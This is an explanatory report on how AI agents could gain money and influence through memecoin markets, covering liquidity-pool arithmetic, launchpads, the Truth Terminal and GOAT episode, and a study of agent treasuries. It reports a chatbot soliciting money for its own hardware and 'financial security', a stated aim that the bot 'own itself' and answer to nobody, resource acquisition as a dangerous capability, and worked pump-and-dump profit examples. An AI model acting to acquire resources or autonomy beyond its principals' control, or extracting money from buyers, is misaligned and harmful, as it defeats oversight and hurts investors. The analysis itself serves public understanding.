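# How AI agents could gain money and influence by moving attention-driven markets

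## How attention becomes a price, and a price becomes money

An attention-driven asset is one whose price depends mainly on how many people notice it and expect others to buy. The clearest examples are memecoins, which are crypto tokens (entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). They carry no claim on earnings, and people trade them because of a joke, a person or a story. In the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) likened these tokens to collectibles and attributed their value to speculation and the mood of the market. A few heavily discussed stocks have at times traded similarly, most famously GameStop in 2021, when many small investors bought at once. This is called retail herding, whether or not anyone organises it. Memecoins have no price floor, whereas a falling share eventually becomes cheap relative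 to the company's earnings or assets.

Memecoin buyers are mostly betting on what other buyers will do. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) compares the trade to the economist John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", in which entrants win by guessing which faces the other entrants will pick. Someone who draws a crowd's attention to a token therefore changes what each member expects the others to do, and the token's price depends mostly on those expectations.

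An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, such as by posting or sending payments. Because money helps with almost any goal, an agent might seek it without being asked, and could then rent computing power or hire people. Marino and Juels (2026) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that safety researchers already class acquiring resources as a dangerous capability, partly because a system that can pay for computers is closer to running copies of itself.

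Useful attention is harder to get than the ease of posting suggests. In *Names without information*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 458,174 tokens from four.meme, a launchpad (a site where anyone can create and sell a token in minutes). The tokens shared the same code and paid their holders nothing, so an appealing name could not reflect better earnings. The share of tokens that drew at least one outside buyer in the first hour rose from 34.9% for the least appealing names to 52.8% for the most appealing. But almost all of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared tokens from the same creator, so something about the creators mattered more than the names. It may have been promotion, which happens off the ledger and which the study could not observe. Each reuse of a name also drew less early money than the one before, and half of the copies that appeared within a month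 of the original did so within 1.1 minutes.

### The pool that sets the price

Most shares trade through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that an exchange matches with one another. Memecoins usually trade against a liquidity pool instead. This is a pot of tokens and money under the control of a piece of code, and anyone can buy from it or sell to it at a price that a formula sets. The most common formula, which the crypto exchange Uniswap explains in its documentation, is

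x × y = k

where x is the money in the pool, y is the number of tokens in it, and k is a number that trades leave unchanged. (Fees complicate this slightly, and the examples below ignore them.) A buyer puts money in and takes out just enough tokens to keep the product the same. The price of a very small purchase is x divided by y.

Suppose a token has a total supply of 1 billion, and a pool holds 50 million tokens and $400,000. The price is $0.008, so the market capitalisation (the latest price multiplied by the number of units in existence) is $8 million. A separate holder owns another 50 million tokens, with a paper value (the latest price multiplied by the holding) of $400,000. The holder sells them all to the pool, which then contains 100 million tokens. To keep the product of its tokens and dollars the same, the pool must contain $200,000, so the seller receives the other $200,000. The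 sale cuts the price by 75%, to $0.002, and the market capitalisation by $6 million, to $2 million.

The sale value of a holding is the amount the seller receives for it. Under the pool's rule, someone who sells q tokens receives x × q / (y + q), which is the paper value multiplied by y / (y + q). A holding as large as the pool's stock of tokens therefore sells for half its paper value. Larger holdings sell for a smaller fraction of theirs, and no holding can sell for more than the money in the pool. In the example, the 950 million tokens outside the pool have a paper value of $7.6 million, but if all their owners sold, they would receive $380,000 in total.

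In a deeper pool, with ten times as much of both assets, the same sale of 50 million tokens would bring in about $364,000 and lower the price by only 17%. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (Angeris, Kao and colleagues, 2019) proved that the more a pool holds, the less any one trade moves the price, and that the cost of pushing the price to a chosen level rises in proportion to the reserves. Memecoin pools tend to be shallow, as do the markets where AI agents have mostly traded. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that agents in those markets move prices with their own orders.

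The gap between paper value and sale value exists in stock markets too. In *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012) objected to the standard practice of valuing a large position at the current price, because that price applies only to a very small sale. They drew on studies of large share sales, which found that the price drop grows roughly with the square root of the amount sold. Under that rule, the seller's average loss is two thirds of the final drop, so a sale that pushes the price down by 15% brings in about 10% less than paper value. Their formula works for orderly sales and for drops below about 20%. Selling an entire holding into a small memecoin pool at once is well outside that range.

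### Where the agent's profit comes from

Suppose the original pool holds 50 million tokens and $400,000, and an agent spends $100,000 of its own money to buy 10 million tokens from it. The agent then posts about the token, and other people spend $300,000 to buy 15 million tokens. The agent sells its tokens first, and then the others sell theirs.

| Step | Money in pool | Tokens in pool | Price | Agent's paper value | Agent's sale value |
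|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $400,000 | 50 million | $0.0080 | – | – |
| Agent buys with $100,000 | $500,000 | 40 million | $0.0125 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| Others buy with $300,000 | $800,000 | 25 million | $0.0320 | $320,000 | $228,571 |
| Agent sells 10 million tokens | $571,429 | 35 million | $0.0163 | – | – |
| Others sell 15 million tokens | $400,000 | 50 million | $0.0080 | – | – |

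At the peak price, the agent's tokens have a paper value of $320,000, but they sell for $228,571, a profit of $128,571. The other buyers paid $300,000 and get back $171,429, so they lose exactly what the agent gained. If they hold on after the agent sells, their wallets will still show a paper value of about $245,000, though the pool would pay them only $171,429.

In the second row of the table, the agent's buying has raised the price by 56% and the paper value of its tokens to $125,000, but if it sold at that moment, without fees, it would only get its $100,000 back. *Improved Price Oracles* (2020) shows that pools of this type are path independent when they charge no fee: only the present contents of the pool matter, not the history of trades. Buying and then selling the same tokens therefore returns the pool to its starting state. With a fee, the round trip always costs something, as *From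 Means to Medians* (2025) demonstrates for a trader who pushes the price up and then unwinds. At 1.25% per trade, the agent would get back about $97,500. Angeris and colleagues found that splitting the purchase into smaller ones makes matters slightly worse.

So an agent gains nothing by moving the price with its own money. Any profit it makes is money that later buyers lose. Its own purchase could still help attract those buyers, since people may notice a price that has just jumped by 50%, but the profit would still come from them. This argument covers only trades against the pool. It doesn't cover a trader who also holds another contract whose payout depends on the pool's price, and Angeris and colleagues warned designers not to make such contracts too sensitive to small price movements.

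In a pump and dump, someone talks up an asset they already hold, then sells it to the buyers who respond. Whether a particular case is a crime depends on legal tests, such as those for intent and deception, that a trading record cannot settle. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) uses the more cautious term "pump-and-dump-like", and only for schemes in which wallets acted together, the price rose fast and fell fast, and the group took out more money than it put in.

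### Launchpads and bonding curves

A pool needs money in it before anyone can sell, and a new token starts with none. Launchpads avoid this problem with a bonding curve, which *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) describes as a pricing model that raises the price as people buy more tokens. The best-known launchpad, Pump.fun, opened in January 2024 on the Solana blockchain, whose currency is SOL. It advertises that its coins are tradable immediately and that creators don't have to put in any of their own money.

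Marino and colleagues describe how Pump.fun's curve works. Each token has a supply of 1 billion, of which about 793 million go on sale. The curve applies the same x × y = k rule as an ordinary pool, but it starts as if it already held 30 SOL, a fictitious amount that gives the formula a starting price. The price rises as buyers pay in real SOL. Once they have paid in 85 SOL, bringing the formula's total to 115, the price is nearly fifteen times its starting level and the token "graduates", meaning that the 85 SOL and the remaining 207 million tokens move into an ordinary pool. In September 2025 a token graduated at a market capitalisation of about $69,000, and the SOL in its new pool was worth roughly a fifth of that.

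The fraction shrinks if the token's price keeps rising. Under the product rule, a fourfold rise in price only doubles the money in the pool. In the worked example, the price rose from $0.008 to $0.032 while the money in the pool grew from $400,000 to $800,000. A large market capitalisation is therefore poor evidence of how much money anyone could take out.

On the curve itself, there is no outside depositor. Gafarov notes that sellers can receive no more than the real SOL in the curve, all of which came from buyers, so early profit is a transfer from later buyers to earlier ones. Cao and colleagues measured the transfer for about 211,000 tokens over 30 days each. Outside buyers who lost money lost $143.9 million in total, those who made money gained $136.2 million, and creators gained a net $7.0 million on their own positions. Moving from the earliest to the latest buyer of a token lowered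 the return by about 36 percentage points. The dollar totals include the paper value of unsold tokens at the closing price, so they probably overstate the winners' gains somewhat.

Most launches never reach the point where there is anything to transfer. Of the 655,770 tokens that Marino and colleagues tracked, 4,338 graduated, or about one in 150. In Gafarov's data, which cover 88 hours in late September 2026, 53% of the launches with complete records never held more than 1 SOL in their curve. 方 (2026) reported in a Taiwanese news article, *打擊迷因幣搶先交易 Pump.fun祭出創世區塊手續費*, that 79% of the nearly 9 million tokens the analytics company Bitquery examined stopped trading after their first day.

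An agent that draws a crowd to a new token will also have to compete to buy early. Sniper bots are programs that buy within seconds of a launch, before people can react, and sell to those who come after. 方 reports that Bitquery found traces of them in 28% of 8.2 million launches between October 2025 and October 2026, and that in 21% of launches a wallet linked to the creator traded in the first block, or batch of transactions. Pump.fun responded by announcing an extra fee on first-block trades from 4 December 2026, with an exemption for the wallet that creates the token. Alon Cohen, a co-founder, conceded that the fee would make the practice more expensive but might not end it. Following the early buyers does not work well either. Gafarov simulated an outsider who bought at the first sign of a coordinated group and lost money under all 32 sets of assumptions.

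### Other ways attention pays

Selling tokens to an audience requires either starting money or a chance to buy before others, but earning fees requires neither. *Transaction Fees on Pump.fun*, a help-centre page by Fire Doji, lists a charge of 1.25% on every trade before graduation, of which the token's creator receives 0.30%. After graduation, the creator's share rises to as much as 0.95%, then declines in steps to 0.05% for the largest tokens. Pump.fun introduced this sliding scale in September 2025 after critics complained that a flat 0.05% did little for small creators, according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun adopts dynamic fee model as market share surges past Bonk*. The four trades in the table above total $800,000, so at 0.95% the creator would have earned $7,600. This is far less than the agent's trading profit, but the creator would have earned it without owning any tokens, and half of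 it from holders' sales. People who deposit assets in an ordinary pool also earn a share of the trading fees, but they bear losses when the price moves.

An agent can also make money from tokens it receives as gifts. If an account with a large following mentions a token, everyone who holds that token may benefit, so holders have a reason to send the account some. The recipient pays nothing for the tokens and keeps the whole sale value. In the original pool, a gift of 10 million tokens would sell for $66,667 without publicity, and for about $181,000 if others had first put in $300,000. The agent Truth Terminal came to hold GOAT, a memecoin it went on to promote, through gifts like this. Such a gift also gives the donors and other holders a stake in the agent's popularity, so the agent gains a modest influence over them.

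An issuer or a large holder can also pay someone to promote the asset. The fee may be due whether or not the price rises, so the payer bears the risk. A promoter paid in ordinary money or a widely traded currency doesn't have to sell the asset into a pool with little liquidity.

Finally, an issuer can sell new units while interest is high, as GameStop did in 2021 when it issued shares after a surge in their price. Yu and colleagues describe projects that present AI agents as investors and raised their starting capital by selling a token to the public. On Pump.fun the supply of each token is fixed, so the nearest equivalent is to launch another token. The median on-chain cost of a launch on four.meme was about ten cents, so the main expense is attracting attention. Software for the whole sequence already exists. Marino and Juels cite a "Token Launcher" agent from the developers of ElizaOS,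 a toolkit for building agents. The developers say the agent issues memecoins, manages their pools and runs viral campaigns for them.

An agent usually ends up with a cryptocurrency such as SOL in a wallet, whichever route it takes. Some sellers accept crypto directly. To pay the others, the agent needs an off-ramp, which is an exchange or other service that converts crypto into ordinary money, often after an identity check. Because a blockchain has no bank that can freeze an account or stop a payment, Marino and Juels regard off-ramps as one of the few places where anyone can exert control.

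## Truth Terminal and the Goatseus Maximus token

Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, is a chatbot with an account on the social network X. In October 2024 it endorsed Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin that a stranger had just created. Within about a week the token's market capitalisation passed $300 million, and the crypto press began calling the bot the first AI millionaire, a label that understates how much of the work people did.

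### The bot and its first donor

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, made the bot. In March 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, he launched Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. One of their roughly 9,000 conversations produced a mock religion around Goatse, a notorious shock image from 1999. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that Ayrey goaded the models. In April he released a paper about the religion with Claude as co-author.

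Ayrey then trained Llama, an open model from Meta, on his own chats with Claude. He told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself to keep Claude talking, but that a coding error filled the training data with Claude's refusals of his requests. The result was a crude, attention-seeking version of Ayrey. It first posted on X on 17 June 2024 and usually wrote about Goatse, forests, memes and the future of AI.

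Ayrey recalled in the newsletter brainwormsusa that Truth Terminal had about 40 followers when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across it. On 8 July Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal" and began bantering with it. In its replies, the bot asked for money for its own processor, "AI tunings", "financial security" and a reward for Ayrey, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. The bot posted the address of a Bitcoin wallet that Ayrey had set up, and Andreessen sent $50,000.

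The grant is the closest this case comes to an AI system obtaining money by asking for it. It was paid in a widely traded currency, and the bot's gain did not depend on later buyers losing money. But it came from one rich enthusiast who knew that a person ran the account. Ayrey says Andreessen contacted him privately beforehand to check that the bot was autonomous, and Andreessen later described the money as an unconditional research grant to the bot and to Ayrey.

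### October 2024

By the autumn, hundreds of people had pitched their own tokens to the bot. It first used the name "Goatseus Maximus" on 10 October, according to Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*. In one post that day, it promised to keep writing about the creature "until I manifest it into existence". CoinDesk (2024) reports that several users replied with the address of a new token and the words "Manifestation complete". Someone had made the token on Pump.fun for less than $2. Later that day the bot posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana."

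The bot bought little or no GOAT. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes how an X user invited the bot to share a Solana address so that people could send it tokens, and it replied with one. By the middle of the month, the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000 on paper, and about $21,000 of other memecoins. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis company Arkham, suggests that the people who sent the other coins may have been marketing them.

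On Tuesday 15 October, an X account known for alarming posts about AI made the story sound much stranger. It wrote that Andreessen had sent Bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", and that the agent had now "spawned" a crypto token worth $150 million. GOAT's price doubled by the end of the day. DL News found people repeating that the bot had created its own coin, apparently because they had misread the post. Another DL News article reported that the crypto investor Arthur Hayes was among those who bought when they heard that an AI had launched a memecoin and a religion. Ayrey said publicly that somebody else had made the token, but the price kept rising.

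The table below tracks the token and the bot's wallet from that point, using figures from Arkham, Lazar, Pirate Wires and Walker. Values marked "GOAT only" are 1.93 million tokens multiplied by the token's price.

| Date | GOAT's market capitalisation | Paper value of the bot's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | about $300 million | $656,000 |
| 20 October 2024 | about $520 million | $1.0 million (GOAT only) |
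| 25 October 2024 | about $700 million | $1.35 million (GOAT only) |
| Peak, around November 2024 | about $1.3 billion | $2.5 million (GOAT only) |
| Early 2025 | – | $50 million to $66 million |
| October 2025 | about $80 million | – |

GOAT lost about 94% of its market capitalisation between its peak and October 2025. The bot's account kept growing, from 113,000 followers in October 2024 to nearly 250,000 a year later.

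### What the model did and what people did

Nobody has publicly identified the token's creator, whom Pump.fun lists only under a string of characters. On the day the token launched, Ayrey denied that he or the bot had made it. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar, which leaves a little doubt. The token's early distribution supports his denial. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders together held about 10% of the supply, while Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3%, all of it received as gifts. A creator who meant to profit would normally have kept more, although one person can spread tokens over many wallets.

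Accounts of who controlled the bot's posts conflict. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presents it as a chatbot that generates its content independently, and The Information reported that it promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. DL News wrote that Ayrey monitored the account in case it produced something racist and that, by his own count, he had deleted only two posts, which suggests he supervised posts after publication. However, Blockworks reported in the same month that Ayrey approved the posts before they went out, and Walker states that the bot cannot post without his input.

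Most of these accounts are compatible given Ayrey's fullest descriptions of the process, in which the model wrote the text and he chose what the public saw. He told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he selects among "branches", alternative continuations that the model produces from the same starting point. He told Walker that he tries to choose the branch that best represents the model's intent, and that he steers the model elsewhere only if it is about to post something terrible.

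How much that choice mattered depends on how much the drafts differed. For the GOAT endorsement, Ayrey says he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the token, found that practically every branch endorsed it, and approved the post. If so, someone else choosing among the drafts would have published much the same thing. But this is his own account, he posed the question, and he could have declined to publish. He also had a financial stake in the answer, because people were sending him tokens too. By 25 October his personal 1.25 million GOAT was worth more than $800,000 on paper. In a statement that IQ.wiki reproduces, he said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity, and he reported making no trades since the excitement began.

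The bot had less control over its money than over its posts, because Ayrey managed its wallet. Many people tried to trick it into sending them its tokens, but Lazar points out that they were wasting their time, since it could act only through Ayrey. Humans also did some of the lesser work credited to the bot. Ayrey said it had built a website for GOAT and jointly registered the domain name, but according to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*, it had done neither.

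### The treasury on paper and in cash

Walker gives two figures for the treasury's peak in early 2025, about $50 million and more than $66 million. GOAT can account for only a small part of either, because the 1.93 million tokens the bot held in October would have been worth about $2.5 million on paper at GOAT's highest price. Most of the rest must have been other tokens people had sent in the hope of a mention. Much of that was probably Fartcoin, which took its theme from the bot's posts and reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

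In October 2024, Lazar thought the bot could probably sell its GOAT tokens for a good part of their paper value, because many people were trading the token by then and the bot owned only about 0.2% of the supply. The bot did not try to sell them, and Ayrey had promised to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them.

The treasury made one sale, of Fartcoin, on 21 January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that a financial committee discussed with Ayrey how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market, and accepted an anonymous private offer for part of the holding. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. Some of the proceeds were used to buy more GOAT. Ayrey said the bot's new foundation could now afford to hire a team, give grants and buy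 equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

A private sale avoids the problem of selling a large holding into a pool with little liquidity, but it requires a negotiator and a buyer who will keep a promise, and in this case people provided both. The bot's posts had asked for computing hardware in July 2024, and six months later its treasury could pay for some. Ayrey or his colleagues made every decision about the treasury's money during that time.

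### What the buyers were paying for

Some buyers seem to have cared whether an AI was writing the bot's posts. On 20 October 2024 the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and some holders concluded that a human was writing the posts and began to sell, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Coinspeaker's *GOAT Meme Coin Rebounds after 50% Drop in One Day, What's Happening?* reports that GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day. Ayrey then explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it sees. The price recovered to $0.38.

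If the price swing is taken at face value, about half of GOAT's price depended on the belief that an AI wrote the posts. One episode isn't enough to establish the size of the effect, and memecoins often swing this much. Some sellers may not have cared who wrote the posts and sold because they expected other holders to sell. Still, the price rebounded after a technical explanation of the spelling, which is hard to account for unless many buyers wanted the AI to be real.

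Nine days later, thieves took over Ayrey's personal X account by using fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his web domain. It took him three days to get the account back. The bot's own account and the crypto wallets were untouched. The pseudonymous blockchain investigator ZachXBT (2024) found in *ZachXBT's latest investigation* that the attackers promoted six new memecoins from the account and made $2.178 million, about $750,000 of which went to an address for casino deposits. The tracing linked the takeover to a series of thefts from other people's accounts, which counted against some onlookers' suspicion that Ayrey had staged it. ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player of being behind the series.

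Without using an AI, the attackers made more in those few days than the bot's entire GOAT holding was worth on paper on 25 October. Their other targets had nothing to do with AI. A single token that they promoted from McDonald's Instagram account in August had brought in more than $690,000, while the six they promoted from Ayrey's account averaged about $363,000 each. But Ayrey's account produced over 60% of the roughly $3.5 million that ZachXBT attributes to the series, even though he had far less fame and no customer base like McDonald's. His followers knew him as the man behind Truth Terminal, at a time when any token connected with it might multiply in price.

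The bot's writing had therefore helped attract an unusually valuable audience, and the story of an AI author kept GOAT's price up. But anyone who controlled a trusted account could take money from that audience, whether or not a language model wrote the posts.

### Did the bot talk the market up?

According to one comment that circulated in October 2024, a "highly goal-driven language model" had charmed people into giving it resources, exactly as AI pessimists had feared. The blog amistrongeryet quoted the comment and disagreed, describing the affair as a story about crypto culture. In its account, people found the bot funny, an unrelated person made a coin, and others gave the bot some for fun.

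The order of events indicates that the bot contributed to GOAT's rise. It began posting about Goatse three months before the token existed, and it supplied the token's name. A link to an AI was not enough by itself, since traders had already launched a coin in honour of another AI account, Fi, and that coin failed. Pitching a coin to Truth Terminal was not enough either, since hundreds of people had tried. GOAT had the bot's endorsement, and it rose from nothing to about $150 million in the five days before the misleading post of 15 October. However, the bot was not the only promoter in those five days. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that spot popular memes and promote coins to profit from them.

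From 15 October the price owed much to a false rumour, written by neither the bot nor Ayrey, that an AI had created the token that made it rich. The rumour promoted GOAT better than anything the bot posted, and everyone who already owned the token had a reason to pass it on. Memecoin traders are always short of fresh material, as brainwormsusa observes, and they will build a coin around almost anything. In the same week that GOAT reached $300 million, a token named after Moo Deng, a baby hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, had a market capitalisation of $90 million.

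The bot's own conduct also doesn't fit a scheme well. It had told Andreessen in July that it would use his grant to start a money-making operation, but it did not carry out a pump and dump. Users offered it the tokens, and it kept them while the token's market capitalisation rose to $1.3 billion and fell again. The timeline supports the view that the model gave traders a theme and a reason to prefer this token to thousands of others, but gives little support to the idea that it was steering them.

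### Followers, imitators and a legal owner

The bot's most important influence was probably on Ayrey, who told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour, to take actions on its behalf. He has since hired a team to work on the project and set up a research lab, Upward Spiral, with money from two venture capital firms and an individual investor. The bot ended up with several people working on its affairs, though how far it caused this is debatable, since Ayrey built it and had wanted to do this kind of research anyway.

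Once the bot's posts could move prices, people had a reason to manipulate it. They posted at it constantly and made thousands of memecoins in its honour. According to Pirate Wires, the bot once tweeted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its exposure to crypto talk. Meanwhile, other developers released chatbots built from the start to promote a coin.

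An AI system cannot legally own property, so the gifted tokens were in practice Ayrey's responsibility, and he might have owed tax on them. In October 2024 he said that he would transfer the bot's wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Lawyers then looked for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving him with a large tax bill on paper gains, according to CryptoRank. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which human custodians can enter into contracts for the bot.

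The longer-term plan is for a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to own the wallets, the intellectual property and the bot's other digital assets until AI systems can legally own property. Ayrey says he wants the bot eventually to "own itself" and answer to nobody. In October 2025, Walker still spoke of the non-profit as a future plan.

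## What eleven agent treasuries and their token holders earned

Truth Terminal was the best known of many crypto projects built around an AI agent, and because of its fame it may not be typical of them. In a May 2026 study, Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 crypto projects that a market-data site tags as AI, plus 182 venture-funded companies. They classed 1,035 of these as systems that claim to use AI for investing on public blockchains, and profiled ten of the larger ones. They then calculated profits for eleven projects on the Solana blockchain, both for each project's treasury (the wallet of assets held in its name) and for the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. Only Truth Terminal and ai16z are among both the ten profiled projects and the eleven with calculated profits.

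The ai16z project began in October 2024 as an investment fund with an AI agent as its trader. Its name played on a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and it raised capital by selling a token to the public. In January 2025 it changed its name to ElizaOS to end the confusion with the firm, and its open-source toolkit for building agents now has the same name. Seven of the eleven projects used that toolkit, and ai16z alone accounted for over 80% of the group's combined peak market capitalisation.

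Virtuals Protocol, the other big platform, is a launchpad for agents and their tokens on a blockchain called Base. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. Yu and colleagues left them out of the profit calculation because buyers must first acquire the platform's own currency, which makes it hard to tell who was investing in which agent. They also included only projects with a known treasury address and visible trades, so projects that failed before having both are missing.

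### How the study computes profit

The researchers had no record of individual trades, so they inferred them from changes in each wallet's end-of-day balance. The method counts a rise as a purchase and a fall as a sale, both at that day's median price. Suppose a wallet gains 100 tokens on a day when the price is $1, another 100 at $3, and then loses 100 at $2. The method matches the sale with the oldest tokens and records a gain of $100. It values the remaining 100 tokens at the latest price. If that is still $2, they show a loss of $100 and the wallet breaks even.

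Daily balances do not show whether a wallet bought tokens or received them as a gift, or whether it sold them or moved them to the owner's other wallet. They also omit tokens bought and sold within the same day. Yu and colleagues expect this omission to matter mainly for very active wallets, but those include sniper bots, so some of the fastest profits are missing. The method also counts unsold tokens at paper value.

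A wallet also isn't the same as a person, since one person can own many wallets and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens in one. The paper describes no step for removing exchange wallets, so they may explain some of the strangest entries, such as one wallet's supposed loss of $96.8 million on GOAT.

### What the treasuries and the holders made

The agents' tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks, which mostly came between November 2024 and January 2025, while SOL fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period.

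By the end of February 2026, the eleven treasuries were up $34.3 million in total and the token holders were down $191.7 million. The table below breaks down the holders' results. The totals for Truth Terminal and Zerebro come from the paper, and the others are the mean result per wallet multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Holder wallets | Share in profit | Median result | Total for all holders |
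|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | 26.1% | –$3.93 | –$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | 35.8% | –$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 23.7% | –$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | 26.7% | –$1.85 | –$23.7 million |
| Lola | 21,038 | 25.9% | $0.00 | –$3.0 million |
| ICM | 20,745 | 15.2% | –$21.05 | –$15.0 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6.2% | –$29.69 | –$165.8 million |
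| bAInance Labs | 6,920 | 9.5% | –$0.24 | –$8.1 million |
| kotopia | 3,344 | 27.5% | $0.00 | –$0.1 million |
| TOPKEK | 2,051 | 26.1% | –$0.10 | –$0.1 million |
| Nuclease DAO | 440 | 4.3% | –$10.07 | –$4.0 million |

Aiccelerate DAO accounted for 87% of the net loss but only about 1% of the wallets, and one wallet lost $56.7 million of that. Holders of the other ten tokens lost about $26 million in total. The median return was zero for Lola and kotopia, although according to the abstract it was negative on every platform. For several other platforms, it was a few cents. Most of these wallets can only ever have held very small sums.

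The paper's numbers imply that winning wallets gained about $2.2 billion and losing wallets lost about $2.4 billion, both far more than the net figure. Of the gains, $1.81 billion, or 81.4%, went to 2,590 wallets, an average of about $700,000 each. The abstract calls these the top 1% of wallets, but according to the body of the paper they are the top 1% of the 259,016 wallets that made a profit, or 0.28% of all wallets. The gains were therefore more concentrated than the abstract suggests.

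The paper puts the peak of the holders' combined gains at $2.4 billion in the abstract and $3.85 billion in one passage of the body. It also reports that the gains of ai16z's holders alone reached $2.45 billion, so the larger figure may be the total for all eleven projects and the smaller one a mistake. Both figures are unrealised gains. ai16z's market capitalisation peaked at $2.72 billion, so its holders' reported gain was 90% of the peak value of all its tokens, and they could not all have sold at that price.

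In Truth Terminal's row, GOAT's holders gained in aggregate while the bot's treasury showed a loss. The study lists the bot among projects that raised capital by launching a token, but a stranger launched GOAT. Owning it gave nobody a claim on the treasury, so the two results need not match. The treasury's loss may come from the method, which counts the bot's gifted tokens as purchases at the market price. If a gift was worth $1 million on arrival and $100,000 later, the calculation shows a loss of $900,000, although the bot is $100,000 better off.

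Trades between wallets in the sample roughly cancel out, so the holders' overall gain has to be either the paper value of unsold tokens or money from buyers outside the sample. Despite that overall gain, 53.8% of the wallets lost money.

The treasuries of ai16z, Aiccelerate DAO and Zerebro were in profit, but several smaller ones were not. According to the abstract, treasuries "retain" their gains. However, another table in the paper lists ai16z's assets as only $138,957 on 30 November 2025, down from a peak of $23.0 million. The reported gains and this balance can both be right if the project had already sold its tokens or moved them, since the method counts any transfer out as a sale. In either case, the $34.3 million is not money the treasuries still had.

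### Market capitalisation and the assets behind it

Yu and colleagues also divided each token's peak market capitalisation by the peak value of the assets in the agent's treasury, for seven ElizaOS agents and three from Virtuals. The ratio was about 118 for ai16z and above 10 for eight of the ten agents. Yu and colleagues write that two, Vader AI and Axelrod, exceeded 10,000, but the ratios calculated from their figures are about 5,200 for Vader AI and 10,100 for Axelrod, whose treasury never held more than $2,244.

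The researchers compare these ratios with those of established crypto lending and trading services, which are below 1. That comparison is a little unfair because most of the assets in those services are customers' deposits. Listed companies that hold cryptocurrency are a closer match and trade at one to three times the value of their holdings.

How much an agent can spend depends more on its treasury than on its token's market capitalisation. At its largest, ai16z's treasury was worth less than 1% of its token's peak market capitalisation. For nearly all the agents, the treasury's value peaked days or weeks after the token's price did, and most of the assets were small tokens that would have been hard to sell.

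Yu and Danning Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Amy Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. The paper does not disclose whether either firm held any of the tokens. Its numbers are unflattering to the industry, so the affiliations probably matter more for the researchers' interpretation than for the numbers themselves. The researchers liken the payoff pattern to that of Ponzi schemes, but add that they are not accusing anyone, and they conclude that the market is immature, not that the model is flawed.

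### Whether software or a person traded

None of this shows that AI agents made the trades. A blockchain records that a transaction was approved with a wallet's private key, but not whether a person or a program used the key. Yu and colleagues could inspect the wallets of four of the ten projects they profiled, but could not confirm for any of the four that the software was acting without a human.

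The ElizaOS toolkit is open source, but outsiders cannot tell from its code whether a particular agent can trade. The core software cannot trade, so a developer has to add that ability with one of more than 90 optional plugins, and outsiders cannot see which plugins an agent has. If an agent has a trading plugin, the software puts data such as wallet balances and prices into the language model's prompt, and the model then picks from a list of permitted actions.

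Developers at both platforms told the researchers that real autonomy was rare. The Virtuals team said that most of its agents were basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton" at an advanced level. Of the ten profiled projects, only three actively traded pooled money, and one of those was a public contest between models.

The researchers suggest that agents could run inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can certify what code they ran. This could show that the declared program placed an order, though someone could still have told the program what to buy. The researchers also cite earlier theoretical work, which Yu and Zhao co-wrote, on a drawback of publicity: rivals can anticipate the trades of an agent with a known wallet and profit at its expense.

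### How well language models trade

The ElizaOS team also told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist data. The team had some stake in this view because it planned a marketplace where people would supply the insight, but most of the public evidence supports the claim.

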